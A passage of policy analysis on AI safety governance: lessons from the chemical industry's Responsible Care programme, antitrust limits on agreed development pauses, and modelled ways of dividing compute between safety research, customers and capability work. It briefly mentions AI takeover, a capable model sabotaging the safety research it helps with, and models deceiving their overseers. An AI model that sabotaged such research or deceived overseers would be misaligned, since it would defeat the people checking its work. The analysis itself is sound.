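Neither OpenAI's proposal nor the White House Accord includes a penalty. The American chemical industry tried something similar after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Its trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s and made participation a condition of membership. Members had to follow codes on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. But they assessed their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association had no effective way to punish a company that did little.

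In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care improved faster than other chemical companies. They used the government's inventory of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Members tended to be dirtier to begin with, and after the programme started they improved more slowly than non-members.

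One explanation is that companies joined for the reputation and left the work to others. Customers and neighbours couldn't tell diligent members from idle ones, so idle members got the same benefit for less money. Any AI pledge that lets companies describe their own compliance carries the same risk.

The study has limits. Companies weren't assigned to the programme at random, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't capture. The companies reported their own emissions. Non-members may also have cut emissions partly because the programme raised expectations across the industry, in which case the comparison would understate the programme's benefit.

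The programme also had aims besides reducing pollution. In a later study, Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at chemical plants by roughly two-thirds. A company suffers directly when its own plant explodes, but most of the harm from its emissions falls on other people. Voluntary standards for AI may likewise work best against failures that hurt the developer itself.

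The chemical industry's Responsible Care program eventually required outside certification. The Accord also asks for outside auditors, so it improves on the program's early version. But members that do nothing would be harder to find under an AI pledge, because nobody can count the catastrophes it prevents the way King and Lenox could count emissions each year.

### What antitrust law allows

Companies that add penalties to a promise may break American antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that whether a pause is lawful depends mainly on whether there is an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a developer that decides on its own to pause faces little risk under this law.

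Shared safety research also carries fairly low antitrust risk. Courts judge most cooperation between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. A 1984 law, which Congress widened in 1993, guarantees this treatment for joint research ventures and limits the damages they face if they notify the government. The law doesn't generally protect agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture, so two developers could pool their work on monitoring but couldn't rely on the law to protect an agreement to cap capability research.

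An agreement to pause is much riskier. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal in themselves, whatever the reason for them. A promise between competitors to stop developing and releasing products looks a lot like a limit on output. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be a defence. In the 1970s, an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good for the public.

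Felstead also considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. In one version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still reduces another's output. The features that would make any pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, are also good evidence that the companies have an agreement.

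Under antitrust law, a public promise to match rivals falls between a unilateral decision and an agreement. Companies may lawfully watch one another and respond. But the Federal Trade Commission has taken action against companies that merely invited a competitor to raise prices with them, and a lawyer might describe "we will pause if you do" as an invitation to limit output. Anthropic was more cautious in its June statement, saying only that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did. Such wording carries less legal risk but gives rivals less to rely on.

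Federal prosecutors might well leave a genuine safety pause alone, but customers can sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general can bring their own cases. White House encouragement doesn't by itself make an agreement lawful.

Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue new guidance on when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The agencies have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. He doesn't want a general exemption for AI companies, which could use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion. A law that required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. It would also remove much of the need for matching promises, because a developer could slow down knowing that the law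 bound its American rivals too.

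## How to divide a safety budget

A developer that has decided how much to spend on safety still has to choose what to fund, where the compute and staff should come from, and when to use them. The usual economic answer to the first choice is to divide the money so that the last dollar spent on each kind of work reduces risk by the same amount. If another dollar would reduce risk more in security than in interpretability, the developer should move money from interpretability to security until the two returns are equal.

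### Protecting its own models or helping everyone

Suppose developer A has $500 million to divide between safeguards for its own models and research into methods that it publishes for anyone to use. The table uses invented numbers to show how many percentage points each additional $100 million spent on either one takes off the chance of a global catastrophe.

| | A's own safeguards | Published methods |
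|---|---|---|
| First $100 million | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Fourth | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Fifth | 0.03 | 0.11 |

A should buy two blocks of safeguards and three of published research, which would lower the risk by 1.67 points. The first block of safeguards lowers the risk more than the first block of anything else, but spending the whole budget on safeguards would lower it by only 0.96 points.

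A might buy the first $200 million of safeguards just to keep customers and avoid lawsuits. It earns much less from publishing methods on which its rivals can free-ride, so a purely commercial company would probably fund little of that research. In this example, the $300 million that A spends purely for the public's benefit should therefore all go to published methods.

The value of published research depends heavily on whether the riskiest developer would use it. In the earlier example of three developers with risks of 2, 2 and 10 per cent, halving the careless developer's risk lowers the joint risk by 4.8 points, while halving A's lowers it by 0.9. If both projects cost the same, the published method lowers the expected joint risk more as long as the careless developer has more than about an 18 per cent chance of adopting it. If doubts about adoption make published research worth only half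 as much as in the table, A should buy three blocks of safeguards and two of research.

Commercial pressure is weak for some safeguards, such as security against foreign intelligence services, so these may need public-spirited money too. A's duty to fix or hold back an unacceptably dangerous model also overrides the marginal rule, even if published research would lower the joint risk more per dollar.

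Making research useful to rivals can make it less useful to A. The AI Futures Project warns that a company required to publish its safety code may keep its production code and best algorithms out of the experiments. The findings may then apply less well to the models it uses.

Defences outside the AI industry don't need a careless developer's cooperation. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the American government to invest more in protection against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. A vaccine, for example, works whichever company's model helped the attacker. But such defences do much less against a loss of control over an AI system, so they can't replace research on the models themselves.

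### How quickly the returns fall

Gan's paper on allocating frontier compute uses the same learning rule as the racing model:

speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5√(*s*/0.05)

Here *s* is safety research's share of the developer's compute, and the speed is 1 when that share is 5 per cent. The first 0.5 is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what staff learn by studying models already in use. The last column below shows how a year of learning changes the hazard at every later capability level.

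| Safety share | Speed of learning | A year of learning multiplies later hazard by |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 0.21 |
| 45% | 2.0 | 0.13 |

Raising the share of compute from 5 to 20 per cent speeds learning only 1.5 times, so a year of learning reduces later hazard to about 21 per cent of its original level instead of 36 per cent. The first 5 percentage points cut later hazard by about 40 per cent. A second cut of the same proportion takes 15 more points, and a third takes another 25.

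A developer could learn as much in 18 months with 5 per cent of its compute as in 12 months with 20 per cent. Extra time can therefore substitute for extra compute, but only if the models don't become more dangerous while the researchers work.

Gan assumed the square root rather than estimating it from data. Some safety work probably has increasing returns at first, because a team without enough chips to run its main experiment learns little from having half of them.

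### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

Gan imagines a regulator who wants one developer to do more safety research with the least loss to its customers. In the baseline, as in the racing model, the developer uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent to serve customers, and the chance of catastrophe over 18 months is 75 per cent. The regulator may deprive customers of at most 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received in that period, about 2.1 months' worth, and may delay no capability level by more than 12 months.

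If a developer takes compute for safety research from customers, new capabilities arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it takes the compute from capability research, progress slows, which gives safety researchers more time but also prolongs exposure to the risks at each capability level. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the chips that will become available when capability research is finished.

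At the best split, one more unit of compute has the same value in all three uses, provided that no limit on any use gets in the way. Gan writes this as

*A*σ*y*′(*s*) = ν*b*ᵢ = *Wu*ₓ

The left side is the value of more safety research. It multiplies the hazard still ahead (*A*) by the productivity of safety research (σ) and by how much another unit of compute speeds up learning (*y*′). The middle is the value of serving customers, where *b*ᵢ is the extra service and ν converts it into an equivalent amount of hazard. The right side multiplies the value of further capability (*W*) by how much another unit of compute speeds up capability research (*u*ₓ).

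Gan compares taking compute for safety research from capability research with taking it from customers, when safety research already has 14.8 per cent of compute and customers have 35.2 per cent. Moving one more percentage point from capability research to safety delays the end of the period by about three days. It also cuts the hazard by 25 per cent more than moving a point from customers does, because safety researchers get extra time as well as extra chips. But customers also lose from the delay, so Gan divides each cut in hazard by the services lost.

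| Source of the extra compute | Cut in hazard per unit of lost service |
|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the chips it later releases | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 0.111 |

The best source of extra safety compute depends on how much customers gain when capability research finishes. Gan values services by the square root of the compute behind them. If customers' share of compute then rises from 35.2 to 95 per cent, the value of their services rises by √(0.95/0.352) − 1, or 64 per cent, so delaying the research loses a lot of value. If their share only returns to 45 per cent, the increase is 13 per cent. The two sources are equally good when the increase is 34 per cent, which gives Gan's threshold of 63.5 per cent of compute for customers. Above this threshold, extra safety compute should come from customers,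 and below it, capability research should contribute.

Customer-funded safety research substantially lowers the risk in this scenario, and lowers it more when most of the research is done early. The baseline, full speed, costs customers nothing. Each of the other rules in the table costs them 11.5 per cent, and none delays any capability.

| Rule | Safety share | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
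| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| Two stages | 25.8% for about the first 12 months, then 5% | 52% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% by about month 15 | 51% |

If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the twelve-stage rule lowers it to 14 per cent. Letting the regulator also cut capability research lowers the 51 per cent risk by less than one percentage point. Such cuts matter more with a larger budget. If customers can give up 69 per cent of their services, the best customer-funded rule leaves a 30 per cent risk, and also cutting research lowers it to 21 per cent.

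### What Gan's answer depends on

Where the extra compute should come from depends heavily on several inputs that nobody has measured well. If the threshold is above 95 per cent, some of it should come from capability research, regardless of what happens to the research chips afterwards. If the threshold is below 45 per cent, all of it should come from customers, even if they can never use the research chips.

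| Change to the baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute, instead of 50% | 97% |
| The pace of capability research rises in proportion to its compute | 41% |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, instead of half | 116% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38% |
| Extra service loses its value faster (fourth root instead of square root) | 240% |
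| Customers can give up 34.5% of their services, instead of 11.5% | 107% |

A change in the research share alone could change the answer from one year to the next. Research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, according to figures Gan cites. The threshold at which capability research should always contribute, about 64 per cent, lies between those two shares.

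The fall from 75 to 51 per cent depends on other assumptions. As in the racing model, the productivity of safety research is based on a guess by the AI Futures Project. Two further assumptions are that safety knowledge never goes out of date and that, in the baseline, safety research doesn't make AI models more capable. The most important assumption may be that the danger ends when AI surpasses human experts. In one of Gan's tests the danger continues after that point, and a constant customer-funded rule with the same budget leaves a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe.

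The model also covers only one developer and assumes its rivals never respond. These percentages are useful for comparing rules within the scenario, but they don't predict how much safety a developer would gain by moving a tenth of its compute.

### Spending early or late

In Gan's model, early safety research is more valuable than late research because it lowers the hazard at every later level, not just for the short time left near the end. Customers also lose less when the research is done early, because the developer then has fewer chips and weaker models to divert from them. Under the baseline assumptions, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should fall by at least 10 per cent a month while neither share is at a limit.

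That result arises partly because Gan measures effort by the share of compute, not the number of chips. Researchers therefore learn as much from 5 per cent of compute at the start as they do from 5 per cent 18 months later, when the developer has eight times as many chips. If safety research also benefited from the extra chips, the case for spending early would be weaker but would not disappear.

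The best rules cut spending back to 5 per cent by about month 15, just before the three months that contain three-quarters of the danger at full speed. That cut makes sense for research that only produces knowledge for later use, but it would be reckless for monitoring or for tests of a finished model, which a developer has to carry out while the dangerous model exists. A real developer therefore needs to move money from research towards safeguards as models become more dangerous, and its total safety budget may not shrink.

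The main argument for waiting is that better AI will make safety research faster. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers spent about the same time, five to seven days, on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 per cent and the researchers by 23 per cent. The experiment covered only one problem and two people, but it is evidence that AI can already do some safety research well.

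Gan assumes that better models make capability research ten times as productive over the takeoff period but don't make safety research any more productive, which seems too pessimistic. But safety research would have to become more than 3.2 times as productive before the best plan could shift compute towards it later in the period, and even that might not be enough.

A rough calculation with Gan's learning rule shows that AI would have to make safety research much more productive to justify waiting. If a developer raises its safety share from 5 to 20 per cent for the first 12 months of the takeoff period, it gains the equivalent of six extra months of ordinary safety research. If it instead does so for the last six months, when AI has made safety research three times as productive, it gains nine months' worth by the end, but only four and a half by month 15, when the worst danger begins. Waiting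 also uses about a third more compute, because the developer has more chips by then. The two plans are therefore roughly equal if productivity triples, and going early is better if it rises by less.

Lifland doubts that AI help will arrive in time to solve the hardest problems. The AI Futures Project doesn't believe that companies are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even allowing for their "nebulous plans" to use AI in safety research. A sufficiently capable model might also sabotage the research it was helping with. Before researchers rely on such a model, they need to develop, without its help, ways to check its work.

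Some safety work has to wait, because nobody can study how a model deceives its overseers until a model can deceive them. The case for early spending is therefore strongest for things that take a long time to build and stay useful, such as monitoring systems, secure data centres, experienced staff and methods for checking AI-written research. A developer that has these will also get more out of AI assistance when it comes.

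### When money isn't the limit

More money or compute helps a safety team only if the team has a use for it. A team with ten ideas worth testing and enough chips for three needs more chips. OpenAI's Superalignment team seems to have been in this position, since it repeatedly asked for chips and didn't get them. If a team has more chips than its ideas require, it needs more people or a better theory of what might go wrong.

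The personal blog post *science AI xrisk article* objects to the proposal that companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety. It argues that developers can plausibly improve capabilities by applying more compute to existing algorithms, but "Safety doesn't work like this." That is too sweeping, because some safety work also uses a great deal of compute, such as running a monitor on every action an AI agent takes or testing many versions of a training method. The objection is more convincing for problems that nobody yet knows how to turn into an experiment.

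A developer can also reassign staff, though they are harder to move than chips. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out that Anthropic is also transferring a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. Such a transfer slows capability research and helps safety research, though researchers new to a field need time to become productive.

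A shortage of people or ideas also strengthens the case for slowing capability research instead of taking chips from customers. In Gan's model, if nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, extra chips add little, but a slower pace gives researchers more time for all safety learning, so the threshold rises to 116 per cent.

### Minimum shares of compute

The AI Futures Project's August proposal would write into law the minimums described earlier, 70 per cent of compute for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. The group recommends first trying a safety minimum of 5 to 20 per cent. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

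Reserving a minimum share of compute for customers would address a weakness of safety minimums. In Gan's racing model, requiring a 25 per cent safety share achieves relatively little because companies put all their remaining compute into capability research. If another 70 per cent were reserved for customers, only 5 per cent would be left for capability research. To close a loophole, companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside.

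The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would still advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute would. On that assumption, Gan's formulas imply that the takeoff period would last about 28 months instead of 18 and safety researchers would learn about 1.6 times as fast. By the end of that period, they would have about two and a half times as much knowledge. The extra time and extra compute would contribute about equally to this increase.

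Dean and Larsen propose a cap on capability research instead. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) by a year. They say this is most likely too little to prevent AI from taking over, and governments should use the year to set up something more durable. In August the AI Futures Project thought a limit on risk would be the ideal rule, but by December it preferred compute caps for now.

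A rule of either kind requires trustworthy records. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project argues that almost any restriction on AI research fails if a company can do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Bank examiners have a legal right to enter, but as readers of the AI Futures Project's August post noted, METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so a company could withdraw it just when an audit began to matter.

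Another reader objected that no American statute mentions how companies divide their compute. By that reader's estimate, passing a law, setting up an agency and writing the rules would take four to six years, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to automate software engineering between 2027 and 2030. Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as someone replied, but usually after a disaster, and a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe has to be in place before it happens.

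The other common objection is that American companies that moved compute out of capability research might lose their lead over China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) replies that the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. Companies that moved chips to customers or safety research could move them back if China came close. This reply depends on export controls continuing to keep advanced chips out of China.

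### Redirecting resources when a threshold is crossed

IFP would rather wait for evidence of danger. Its August report responds to the *Pacing the Frontier* statement and proposes a conditional plan for the automation of AI research:

1. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation works with companies and outside experts to identify which automated research could cause severe harm, and sets thresholds for it.
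2. If a company crosses a threshold, the government considers incentives to move compute and staff away from that research.
3. Those resources go to serving customers and building new applications, or to model safety and society's defences.

The center's guidelines would cover how to divide resources between capability research and safety, and how to move them without ruining the companies. IFP doesn't think the automation seen so far justifies carrying out the plan, and doesn't ask anyone to commit to the guidelines in advance. It favours preparations that would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small.

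IFP's plan is easier to support than a fixed minimum for people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development, because they think the thresholds may never matter. But IFP doesn't specify the thresholds, the incentives or the split between customers and safety, and these details would determine what the plan achieves. Compute that moves to customers helps safety research only by giving it more time. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that "no one knows" what pacing means in operation, and warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first.

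A trigger can also come too late. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) suggests that companies devote 25 per cent of their compute to safety once a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more as scores rise. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and in the AI Futures Project's model, AI outperforms top experts at about 210. ptd concedes that the commitment is not enough and presents it as a precedent that companies might accept. In Gan's scenario, where most of the danger comes in the last three months, a company that waited for a score of 205 would have very little time to use what its researchers learned.
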